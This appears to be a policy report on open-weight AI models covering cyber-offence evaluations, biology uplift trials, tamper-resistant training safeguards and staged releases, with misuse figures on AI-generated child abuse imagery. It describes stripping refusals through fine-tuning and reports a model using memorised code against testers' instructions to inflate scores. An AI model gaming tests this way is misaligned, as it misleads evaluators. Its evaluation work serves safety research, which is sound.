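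The remaining dependence matters mostly to the extent that switching is hard. A ministry that can retrain its system on another company's model within three months has little to fear from any one supplier. Sharma thinks most adopters can still switch this easily, but expects switching to become harder as they build up tools, staff and adapted models around one model family.

### Two readings of China's offer

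At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi Jinping presented China as a provider of international public goods in AI. Twenty-nine countries had just agreed to found a World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered in the city. CKGSB Knowledge's *China's AI push to the Global South* (2026) reports that in September Xi proposed an open-source AI community to the BRICS group of emerging economies.

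In economics, a public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can be kept from using. Published weights come close to this definition, but the computing power to run them does not, because a chip busy with one user's request can't serve another, and its owner can refuse customers. Future models don't meet it either until somebody publishes their weights.

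The favourable reading emphasises access to the weights. Xinhua's *China's AI models bring innovation, opportunities, not threats* (2026), a commentary from China's state news agency, compares building on them to owning a house instead of renting a room. One of its examples fits the comparison poorly. It reports that weather services in more than 40 countries use a Chinese warning system, but they do so through the cloud, and only seven have customised versions.

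Sharma bases the critical reading on the history of telecommunications. In 2006 the Chinese company ZTE offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion in credit to build a national network. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years, but Ethiopia had awarded the contracts without competition and lost bargaining power. It split the next contract between ZTE and Huawei to regain some of that power. Sharma sees the same approach in Egypt, where Huawei opened a cloud region together with an Arabic language model. In Malaysia, the government announced a "sovereign" system in 2025 that ran DeepSeek's model on Huawei chips, then withdrew the announcement within a day under US pressure.

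Views differ within the Global South. At a forum in Cairo, a Latin American research official welcomed Chinese open models, while Egypt's former prime minister, Essam Sharaf, warned that AI could deepen dependence on foreign software, data and computing power. Xinhua's *China provides practical pathway for Global South countries to seize opportunities* (2026) reported both views, although its headline mentions only the opportunities.

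The evidence so far points more to wider access than to a new dependence on China. By mid-2026, Chinese models appeared in the national projects of only six countries, and about three-fifths of the foreign base models were American. Some of Southeast Asia's main regional models deliberately combine American and Chinese bases. Sharma's warning is mostly a forecast, and the case for it would be stronger if governments stopped mixing suppliers or if new Chinese models ran well only on Chinese chips. DeepSeek has designed a data format for Chinese chips, but engineers can still move its models to American ones in days. The warning already applies more strongly to governments that get the model, cloud and training from one supplier. Kazakhstan's national model, for example, was built with direct technical help from a Chinese company and is reportedly based on a closed model.

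### Who bears the risks

The people who benefit from a release and the people it endangers are only partly the same. Suppose 1,000 firms each save $208,000 a year by switching to an open model, as in the example of the firm that answers complaints, and fraudsters use the same model to take $50 million from 10,000 people. The firms gain about four times what the victims lose, but each victim loses $5,000 and receives nothing from the firms except perhaps slightly lower prices.

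The developer and its distributors accept little of this risk. Moonshot's licence disclaims all liability for what the model does, and Nvidia tells users on its K3 page that they are responsible for adding safeguards. A fraud victim, who never agreed to the licence, might still sue but would have to identify the fraudster or persuade a court that the developer was at fault.

Defenders do not benefit equally either. In the earlier example of a software flaw, a release reduced the damage only if users installed the patch quickly enough. A bank with its own security team might be safer after the release, while a clinic with no technical staff might be less safe. The clinic could download the same model but would need someone who knew how to use it.

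Poorer countries may also see the risks differently. According to Stanford FSI, governments that seek more control over AI worry more about dependence than about biological attacks or cyberattacks. The near-term dangers they recognise include the loss of informal jobs and a fall in the value of their workers' labour in global supply chains. Closed models can cause these harms too, so the marginal risk of openness is only the harm added by cheaper and wider access. But an AI-assisted pandemic would reach even people who had never used a computer, and the countries with the weakest health systems would probably suffer most.

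Very few of the people affected by a model's release have any say in it. Moonshot, in Beijing, decides whether to publish a model, and its decision affects a farmer in Uganda either way. If Moonshot withheld its next model as too dangerous, a large American company could buy access to a closed one, while a Ugandan language project might have to keep using an old model or go without one.

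## Tests of what open-weight models can do in dangerous fields

The danger of releasing a model depends first on what the model can do. Hacking is the easiest dangerous ability to test, because a government can build a mock company network and measure how far into it a model gets. Researchers can't stage a pandemic to test a model, so there is less evidence on biology, and it comes from written exercises and harmless laboratory work.

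### How the UK institute measures the lag

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, has tested models' cyber abilities since 2023. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models managed apprentice-level tasks in 2023 and began to complete expert-level ones in 2025. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with earlier closed models.

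Each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Each task tests a single skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or attacking a website. AISI grades the tasks by the experience a person would typically need. Eighteen suit a technical person who knows little about security, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years' experience, and 8 an expert with more than ten.

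AISI calculates the lag by finding a closed model that scored about as well as the open one and comparing their release dates. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, scored about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest closed models of four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also ran the models on simulated networks, where a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack. One network, "The Last Ones", imitates a company with about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. It got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among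 the best models at hacking even when it was new.

AISI concluded that open models trailed by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025. The 4-to-7-month estimate is for GLM-5.2, the best open model at the time. V4-Pro was further behind on the network.

The open models were also cheaper. The short-task costs in the table cover only tasks that both models in the row solved every time.

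| Test | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Short task, average cost | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
| Short task, average cost | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | V4-Pro: $0.28 |
| Network attack, 100 million tokens | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: $46; V4-Pro: $1.19 |

An attacker could pay for 71 network runs with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, though repetition helps only if the model has some chance of succeeding. These costs use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open models through other providers, so real costs may differ.

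AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not adjust its set-up to maximize their performance. It also gives the network results less weight than the short-task results, since it has fewer networks and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. No defenders were watching the networks, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms.

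### Time for defenders to prepare

AISI values the lag between closed and open-weight models as time to prepare, much as Lambert called it a buffer. Defenders with access to the best closed models can use those months to find and fix weaknesses.

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw) without human help. It tried to use the time before open-weight models had similar abilities by giving access only to trusted defenders. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) of Anthropic report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that these defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. About four months after the announcement, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with strong abilities of the same kind. The number of flaws found does not show how many repairs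 had reached users by August.

Defenders can't know in advance how long they have before open models catch up, and past lags are only a rough guide. AISI warned in July that its estimate of the lag did not predict whether open models would repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Defenders may also have more time than the gap between two product launches suggests. Moonshot began offering Kimi K3.1 Pro as a service in October 2026 but did not publish the weights until November, and until then it could still monitor customers and block them.

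### Kimi K3: a few months behind, but much weaker

Moonshot introduced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a joint evaluation, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

ExploitBench tests models on 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The model receives a known flaw and scores points for how much control it gains. The leading US models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, while K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The most serious result is the ability to run any code on the target, which the leading US models achieved for 20 of the 41 flaws on average and K3 achieved for none.

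On "The Last Ones", K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models. K3 completed the test in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models succeeded six and seven times in ten. If K3's true success rate is 10% and attempts are independent, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success.

UK AISI and CAISI call these results preliminary, and they based their overall cyber score for K3 on ExploitBench alone. They tested the US models without their usual filters, and K3 attempted the attacks it was given. Removing the filters is the right way to compare abilities, but it understates how useful K3 might be to a criminal, who can't normally get the unfiltered US models.

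The next table lists these scores alongside two other sets of results. The Mythos Preview score comes from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Z.ai published the GLM-5.3 and Mythos 5 scores in August, as Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters.

| Model | Weights | Released in 2026 | ExploitBench score | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | April | 57% | CAISI |
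| GLM-5.2 | Open | June | 24% | UK AISI and CAISI |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Closed | June | 78% | Z.ai |
| Kimi K3 | Open | July | 32% | UK AISI and CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | August | 54% | Z.ai |

Small differences between rows mean little, because testers set up the models differently. CAISI's own report gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21%, for example.

GLM-5.3 came within three points of Mythos Preview's score from four months earlier but was 24 points behind the newer closed model, Mythos 5. K3's lag was similar. CAISI had found GLM-5.2 about level with February's Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks overall. If that also holds for ExploitBench, closed models passed K3's score between February and April, three to five months before K3 appeared. By July, the leading closed models scored more than twice as high as K3.

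The gap in ability between open-weight and closed models depends on how far behind the open-weight models are in time and how fast closed models improve. CAISI combines test results by placing models and tasks on one scale, where a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). On CAISI's charts, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten.

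A government that tracks only how many months open models lag behind closed ones can miss a growing gap in capability. In a made-up example, closed models gain 50 points a month and open models follow exactly five months behind, so the gap is 250 points. At that gap, the best open model has a 19% chance of solving a task that the best closed model solves half the time. If closed models start gaining 150 points a month and the lag stays at five months, the gap grows to 750 points and the open model's chance falls to about 1%.

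The Decoder suggests that K3 was weaker at hacking than at general tasks because Moonshot trained it largely on Claude's answers, as the US government alleges. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those answers would contain few examples to learn from. This explanation is plausible but unproven. Moonshot's next model did far better.

### Newer open models

Z.ai's August figures show GLM-5.3 slightly ahead of Mythos 5 at finding flaws (84.5% to 83.8%) but well behind at turning them into exploits. In October, independent tests by Japan's AI Safety Institute confirmed that GLM-5.3 had progressed, finding it more than twice as good as its predecessor at building exploits, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Barry's index of several cyber tests puts GLM-5.3 6 to 7 months behind, a longer lag than ExploitBench alone suggests.

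The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents. The model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that memory helped the model in separate tests, in which Irregular planted flaws in well-known open-source programs and asked the model to find them. Code that GLM-5.3 remembered from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original program can find a planted flaw by spotting what has changed, but this doesn't help it find flaws that were already in the original. The model repeatedly used remembered code even when Irregular forbade it. Irregular had seen closed models rely on memory too, so this inflates the scores of both open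 and closed models.

Real software is a harder test than planted flaws. For *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published for Firefox but not yet delivered to users. GLM-5.3 built working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 of computing per version. The fastest took 12 hours. However, preparing the experiment cost over $100,000, and a similar sum spent on Chrome produced no successful attack. The attacks on the most recent versions also depended on a previously unknown flaw, which Mozilla repaired on 27 October after Epoch reported it. A head start therefore helps defenders little where fixes reach users slowly. Ament and colleagues draw no conclusion about whether open models help attackers more than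 defenders overall.

In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported tests on three new networks with stronger security than "The Last Ones". *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) gives the counts. On the first network, K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, too small a difference to separate them. K3.1 Pro also completed a harder version once, while Mythos 5 came close. Each of K3.1 Pro's successful attacks cost about $42. Mythos 5 dates from June, so AISI judged that the lag had broadly held while freely available models had become more capable.

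Moonshot reported reducing the hacking data used to train K3.1 Pro, but the model still performed at least as well as a closed model that Anthropic restricts. It might have done even better without the reduction. K3.1 Pro also refused none of AISI's tasks, which is a separate issue from how well built-in safeguards withstand deliberate attempts to remove them.

Neither K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could complete Zero Energy, AISI's hardest network, which has no deliberately planted route for the attacker. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two closed models in its title succeeded in every run they completed, with their cyber safeguards switched off. The gap between the best open and closed models therefore remains wide, even though an open model has caught up with the level closed models had reached in June. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects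 open-weight models to reach the current level of closed models in 2027.

None of these networks had human defenders, who might notice an intruder and shut down the affected machines. AISI says the new results do not necessarily mean that a model could break into a well-defended company. They are more informative about small organisations whose security nobody watches closely. The testers had also already decided to attack a chosen target, so the results can't show how many criminals would do the same, or how many would have used another model if the tested one had stayed private.

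### Trials of uplift in biology and chemistry

CAISI asked GLM-5.2 a set of sensitive biology questions. The model answered more of them than the US models did, and in more detail. CAISI did not score whether the answers were correct, so the result shows how readily the model answers such questions but gives little evidence of how much help it could provide.

Uplift trials measure how much a model helps people by comparing the results of those given the model with the results of those who can use only the internet. OpenAI ran such a trial with GPT-4 in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), and Meta ran one with its open-weight Llama 3.1 in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) describes a trial of attack planning. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman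 and colleagues, 2026) tested laboratory work rather than written work.

| Trial | Participants | Task | Result with a model, compared with the internet alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students | Written questions about stages of creating a biological threat | Accuracy higher by 0.88 points out of 10 for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, neither statistically significant |
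| Meta | Pairs of people with low or moderate skill | A six-hour exercise in planning a fictional chemical or biological attack | No significant uplift |
| Anthropic | Small groups | Up to two days to plan the acquisition of a biological weapon | Average score of 63%, compared with 25% |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Laboratory tasks related to producing a virus | 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% |

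The newer model in Anthropic's trial greatly improved written plans, which suggests that the weak results of 2024 were partly due to weak models. But a better plan does not guarantee success in the laboratory, where much depends on manual skill and on noticing what has gone wrong. In the laboratory trial, access to models from mid-2025 did not help more novices finish.

However, that trial could easily have missed a real effect. Only nine of the 153 people completed the core tasks, so even a doubling of the success rate might have gone undetected. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 69% of them succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the group without models, a difference that chance could just about explain. Models of that period probably gave novices at most modest help with practical work. Extending this conclusion to the much stronger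 models of late 2026 would be a mistake.

Three of the four trials tested closed models. All four used the internet as the comparison, so they estimate what a model adds to a search engine. A trial could better estimate the marginal risk of releasing an open model by giving a third group a filtered closed model and a fourth group the best existing open model. Such a trial still could not reproduce a real attacker's motives, fear of arrest or difficulty in buying materials.

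### Developers' worst-case assessments

In August 2025, OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with about 120 billion weights. The company first tested what other people could turn the model into by fine-tuning it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe training one copy to be as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking, with refusals removed. The biology copy practised on threat-related tasks with access to a web browser. A well-funded attacker might do the same after release, though few attackers have OpenAI's expertise.

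Wallace and colleagues found that both versions did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company judged to be below its threshold for high risk in either field. The biology version might have been slightly more capable than the open models people could already download, but it was not a substantial advance. OpenAI published the open-weight model.

This test is better evidence about an open release than a test of the original weights, because it allows for fine-tuning by others. But the developer is still judging its own product, and the evidence is the model's scores rather than how well people perform tasks with its help. Meta's trial measured people's performance directly, but it used Llama 3.1 as Meta had prepared it, so it could not rule out greater uplift from a version that someone had retrained for the purpose.

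OpenAI's reasoning would also be harder to repeat today. In August 2025, OpenAI could point to a stronger closed model that it still considered safe enough by its own standard. Other closed models were already past that point, including Opus 4, which Anthropic had put under stricter protections in May because of the biological risk. If open models trail by about as much in biology as in hacking, they reached the level of Opus 4 around the end of 2025. AISI's study can't confirm this, because AISI warns against applying its cyber results to any other field.

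## Experiments on safeguards that last after release

The weak claim depends on safeguards that keep working after the developer loses control over who uses a model. People can often remove the refusals trained into open-weight models, and thousands of copies without refusals already circulate, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* Researchers have therefore tried to build models that never learn the dangerous material, or that take a lot of training to relearn it.

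Researchers usually measure a safeguard's resistance by retraining the protected model on the withheld subject and recording how much text or computing power it takes to restore the knowledge. Small experimental models are too weak to show dangerous abilities, so several of these experiments withhold ordinary medical knowledge instead.

### Leaving material out of the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some of them on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The filter searched each document for words on a list, such as "pathogen", and kept any document with fewer than two of them. In one version, a small AI model then decided which of the other documents to remove. The stricter version removed all of them, which was about 8% of the documents in the main training phase.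 Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on harmless biology questions that experts had written as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original multiple-choice test, so the researchers discarded questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on the proxy questions but no worse on unrelated subjects. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 305 million tokens about the withheld topics, over ten times as much retraining as models with safeguards added after training could resist. Retraining on unrelated text, which ordinary users often do, did not restore the knowledge either.

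A filter can also work on single words. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) withheld medical knowledge from models with up to 1.8 billion weights by hiding individual medical tokens and keeping the rest of each document. Their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents had a weaker effect, equivalent to using about one-thirtieth of the computing power. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. It could still learn to refuse medical questions, which counters the concern that a model must understand a danger to refuse to help with it.

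The factor of 7,000 describes how little the model knew at first, which is different from how hard it is to teach. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) show in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that a model can know little about a subject and still be easy to teach. They trained specialised biology models with up to 3 billion weights and left viral proteins out of the training data. As the models grew, the filtered ones gained only 36% of the usual improvement in predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% of it for other proteins. Retraining then restored nearly all of the lost ability for less than $80 of computing. The cost rose with model size, so it might become a real obstacle for much larger models, but anyone could obtain the withheld data.

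OpenAI's researchers found one version of data filtering ineffective for gpt-oss, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). Developers rarely say how much text they removed, so it is hard to tell why filtering works in one model and not in another.

### Making a skill costly to restore

Other methods train the model to resist relearning. Most try to make a finished model "unlearn" a subject. Casper and colleagues report that independent testers have consistently undone such methods within several hundred steps of retraining, and that the methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

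Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, got a much stronger result by suppressing medical knowledge while the model was still learning everything else. They first removed the 20% of the training text with the most medical content. A normal training step adjusts the model's weights to make text easier to predict. After every 50 normal steps, they added one step in the opposite direction, which made some of the removed medical text harder to predict.

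They then retrained each model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model. The table gives the results for models with about 1 billion weights. The error scores, taken before retraining, measure how much less probability each model gave to the correct answers to test questions than the unfiltered model did. A good method has a high score for medicine and low scores for everything else.

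| Method | Retraining needed (tokens) | Added error, medicine | Added error, biology | Added error, general subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing documents | 0.10 million | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.03 |
| Hiding single tokens | 0.23 million | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.12 |
| Unlearning after training | 0.15 million | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.16 |
| Suppression during training (DETER) | 2.09 million | 4.09 | 0.59 | 0.16 |

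Suppression took 20 times as much retraining to undo as removing documents did. It modestly reduced performance in biology, the most closely related subject that Glarou and Jaggi wanted to keep. The advantage in retraining grew with model size, from a factor of 3 in their smallest model. Hiding single tokens, which had removed so much knowledge from Rathi and Radford's model, only doubled the retraining needed.

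Still, an attacker could reach the unfiltered model's level with 2 million tokens, one ten-thousandth of the roughly 20 billion the model was trained on. The method is promising because of its trend, but nobody has shown that the trend continues in models a thousand times larger.

### Keeping risky knowledge in removable parts

Filtering produces one model with the same gaps for every user, so a developer that wants to give vetted virologists a fuller version has to train a second model. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between the technology company AE Studio and Anthropic, describes an attempt to get both versions from a single training run.

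The GRAM method adds a small module to every layer of the network for each risky subject. The shared weights learn from general text as usual. When the model trains on a virology paper, the shared weights and the virology module predict the text together. The module always learns from the result, but the shared weights learn from it only some of the time (half in the main experiment). Most virology-specific knowledge therefore collects in the module. A developer could delete the module before publishing the weights and keep the complete model for trusted users.

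The main experiment used a model with 800 million weights and separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Deleting a module removed the model's knowledge of that subject about as well as filtering the subject out of the training data, and general performance stayed close to that of a model trained on everything. Retraining on about half a million tokens restored little more knowledge than it did in a filtered model, but it mostly reversed the effects of an unlearning method. Roland and colleagues chose this amount to represent an attacker with limited means, and they expect more retraining to restore part of the knowledge even in filtered models.

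One training run produces 16 versions of the model, since each of the four modules can be present or absent. GRAM may also work better than filtering when the training text is imperfectly sorted. When Roland and colleagues labelled only half of that text by subject, filtered models predicted the withheld subjects as well as an ordinary model does after 85% of its training, compared with 60% for GRAM. Even 60% is far from no knowledge of those subjects, although part of it reflects general language skill that applies to any subject.

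The results held in models from 50 million to 5 billion weights. Z.ai and Concordia AI object in their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that this is still small scale. Roland and colleagues also measured how well the models predicted text rather than how well they performed real tasks, and did not test whether the separation survives the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. Amodei of Anthropic cited the work in July 2026 as a possible way to make open models safer. But in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, Anthropic calls the results preliminary and says it has not used GRAM in any Claude model and may never do so.

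### How much resistance would be enough

Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one retraining run like those in *Deep Ignorance* costs about $50 in rented chips. Even if a safeguard cost 100 times as much to undo, an attacker would spend only $5,000. The larger obstacles may be finding suitable text and knowing how to use it. O'Brien and colleagues kept their collection of removed documents private to avoid making that text easier to find, but Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much harder the search for text makes an attack.

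A group that retrains a model to remove its safeguards can also publish the result, so others don't have to repeat the work. A lasting safeguard therefore has to stop the most capable group willing to share, which is much harder than stopping a typical criminal.

A model can also use dangerous information that it never learned. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models answered biology questions well. Adding a safeguard that disrupts how a model processes such passages prevented this, but no combination of defences held when the testers also retrained the model. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right passage could read it themselves, which limits how much the model adds. That is less reassuring for complicated projects, where much of the difficulty is knowing what to look for and how to combine what is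 found. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of whether a large model ignorant of a subject can search as effectively as one that understands it.

Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems, several of which affect how far anyone can trust these results. Larger models learn more from fewer examples, so they may need stricter filters, and they may also infer dangerous facts from harmless text. Safeguards that withstand one kind of tampering often fail against another, and no standard test covers every kind.

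### Why biology suits these methods better than hacking

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for knowledge that is precise and comes from a small share of documents. This would explain why it succeeded with specialised biology but has done little to prevent toxic language, which doesn't depend on particular facts. Much of the knowledge needed for a biological attack is similarly specialised, and a model can be very useful to most people without it.

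Hacking depends more on general programming skill. A model that can read unfamiliar code, notice a mistake and write a program to test it has much of what it needs to repair the flaw or exploit it. Removing all the text that teaches those skills would ruin the model for software developers. Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering can limit offensive hacking without also weakening defence, and Anthropic warns that some skills may be impossible to separate from general knowledge by any method.

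GRAM's cybersecurity module learned from research papers, and the experiment measured how well the model predicted such papers, so the result is weak evidence of whether the model could break into a computer. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a discouraging example, since it matched Claude Mythos 5 at hacking even though Moonshot says it cut hacking data.

Withholding biology also has drawbacks, because vaccine research and weapons research share much of their knowledge. Casper and colleagues review evidence suggesting that filtering lasts better when it removes a whole scientific field rather than a niche topic, but a broader filter also removes more useful knowledge. A vaccine laboratory could teach an open model the missing material at little expense, but only because the filter doesn't stop anyone, including an attacker, from doing so.

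### Releasing in stages

A developer can also delay publishing the weights while it tests the model and watches how a limited group uses it. This gives the developer a chance to find problems while it can still change the model or cancel the release, and gives defenders time to prepare. The delay does not itself strengthen the safeguards in the weights.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* bases the release decision on the risk that remains after outsiders have modified the model. If the risk is broadly acceptable even for maliciously retrained versions, the developer publishes the weights. If it is tolerable only with precautions, the developer releases the model in stages or restricts access to approved users. If the model crosses a red line, such as one for biological threats, the developer suspends the release. The framework also recommends stricter limits for open models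 than for closed ones with the same abilities.

No controlled experiment compares staged releases with immediate ones, so the evidence comes from individual cases. The clearest recent case is Z.ai's GLM-5.3. According to the framework, which Z.ai co-wrote, vetted security partners examined the model first. Z.ai then gave wider access through its own service and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Even after this process, the published model built working attacks on Firefox in Epoch AI's later tests. The benefit of staging the release depends on what the partners repaired before the weights were public and on whether Z.ai would have stopped the release if they had found something worse.

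Casper and colleagues also consider ways to give people part of a model before a full release. A developer could let users run some layers on their own machines and keep the others on its server. This would slow the model down, and nobody knows how easily users could reconstruct the missing layers. The developer could instead publish encrypted weights that work only with its cooperation, but current methods handle only models with tens of millions of weights, and Kimi K3 has at least 28,000 times as many.

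### What developers of open models report

Casper and colleagues read the technical documentation for ten of the most downloaded open-weight language model families of 2025, one per developer. They looked for any mention of choosing training data for safety.

| What the documentation includes | Models |
|---|---|
| A dedicated section | IBM's Granite-3.3 |
| A paragraph | OpenAI's gpt-oss, NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano, Microsoft's Phi-4 |
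| One to three sentences | Alibaba's Qwen3, Google's Gemma 3 |
| No mention | DeepSeek-R1, LG's EXAONE-Deep, GSAI-ML's Llada-8B, Z.ai's GLM-4.5 |

Some of these passages are about later training, not removing dangerous material from the original training text. None of the ten developers mentioned training a model to resist tampering or releasing it in stages. Only OpenAI reported testing retrained versions of its model, as it did with gpt-oss. Özcan and colleagues add that OpenAI delayed gpt-oss to run more safety tests, while DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable tests.

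The survey covers what developers wrote, and Casper and colleagues stress that a developer may have used a safeguard without mentioning it. Several developers also published filtering models to run alongside their main models, though users can leave the filters out.

Practice has changed somewhat since then. Z.ai reported none of these measures for GLM-4.5 but released GLM-5.3 in stages, and Moonshot now describes removing hacking data. Neither example shows that the published weights resist retraining.

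### Who would pay for lasting safeguards

Casper and colleagues think private developers have little incentive to fund research on lasting safeguards. The research is expensive and may fail, and even a successful safeguard will resist only a limited amount of tampering. A developer may not learn that a filter has failed until the end of a long training run, and would then have to pay to start again.

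If filtering dangerous material out of training data succeeds, most of the benefit goes to people who would otherwise have become victims, not to the developer's customers. Customers may notice only that the model has less knowledge than competing models. The public benefit also depends on what other developers do. If five companies publish equally capable models and only one filters out dangerous biology data, an attacker can download one of the other four. Each company therefore has a reason to wait for the others, even if all five would prefer that everyone filtered. A legal duty on all of them could change this, but only where governments can enforce it.

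Özcan and colleagues warn that a single serious misuse could turn the public against open models altogether. Open developers therefore share an interest in safeguards, but any one company can benefit from the others' work on them without contributing.

Consistent with this account, none of these studies came from a leading developer of open models. O'Brien and colleagues worked mainly at the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, and several of Maiwald's co-authors also worked at the institute. Glarou and Jaggi worked at a Swiss university. Anthropic, which keeps its own models closed, contributed to the work on GRAM and employed one of the two researchers who filtered single tokens.

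Modular training might improve developers' incentives, because they could recover some of the cost of the safeguard by selling the complete model to vetted customers and publishing a version without the risky modules. But Roland and colleagues expect that using GRAM in a commercial model would take significant effort and add complexity that leading developers may prefer to avoid.

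## Recorded misuse and recorded defence

Tests estimate what criminals could do with an open-weight model, and investigators have records of what some criminals have done, though these rarely identify the model. The records are most detailed for sexual images, because these circulate where investigators can find and examine them.

### Sexual images of children

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation, has legal permission to view and assess child sexual abuse material. Its analysts search for the material and follow up reports from the public. In 2025 they found 8,029 AI-generated images and videos showing realistic abuse, according to *Harm without limits* (IWF, 2026). The number of videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the analysts identified 6,310 still images in the first half of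 2026, 40% more than in all of 2025.

The 40% rise partly reflects a low starting point. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports that the 2025 total, including videos, was only 14% higher than the year before. That implies about 7,000 items in 2024, almost all still images, so still images fell by about a third in 2025 before rising again. The pace in 2026 is still much faster than in 2024 or 2025.

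Totals also depend on where analysts look and what the public reports, according to IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*. The 2025 items came from 491 reports, an average of about 16 items per report, compared with about 36 in 2024. A few large collections can therefore noticeably change a year's total.

The counts do not show which models offenders used. The IWF thinks the release of several open video models in 2025 may have contributed to the rise in videos, but it can't separate that effect from changes in its own searches. Offenders' conversations are better evidence. On some dark web forums, IWF analysts have seen users warn against hosted services such as Grok Imagine, xAI's image generator, because the company might keep records that identify them. Some forums ban anyone who tries to use such services. On one forum in December 2025, analysts counted 202 fine-tuned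 models, some trained on pictures of identified victims.

These offenders choose open models because nobody monitors their use, which counts against the strong claim as applied to this misuse. Openness clearly adds harm here, because a hosted service could refuse to train a model on a victim's pictures and report the customer who asked.

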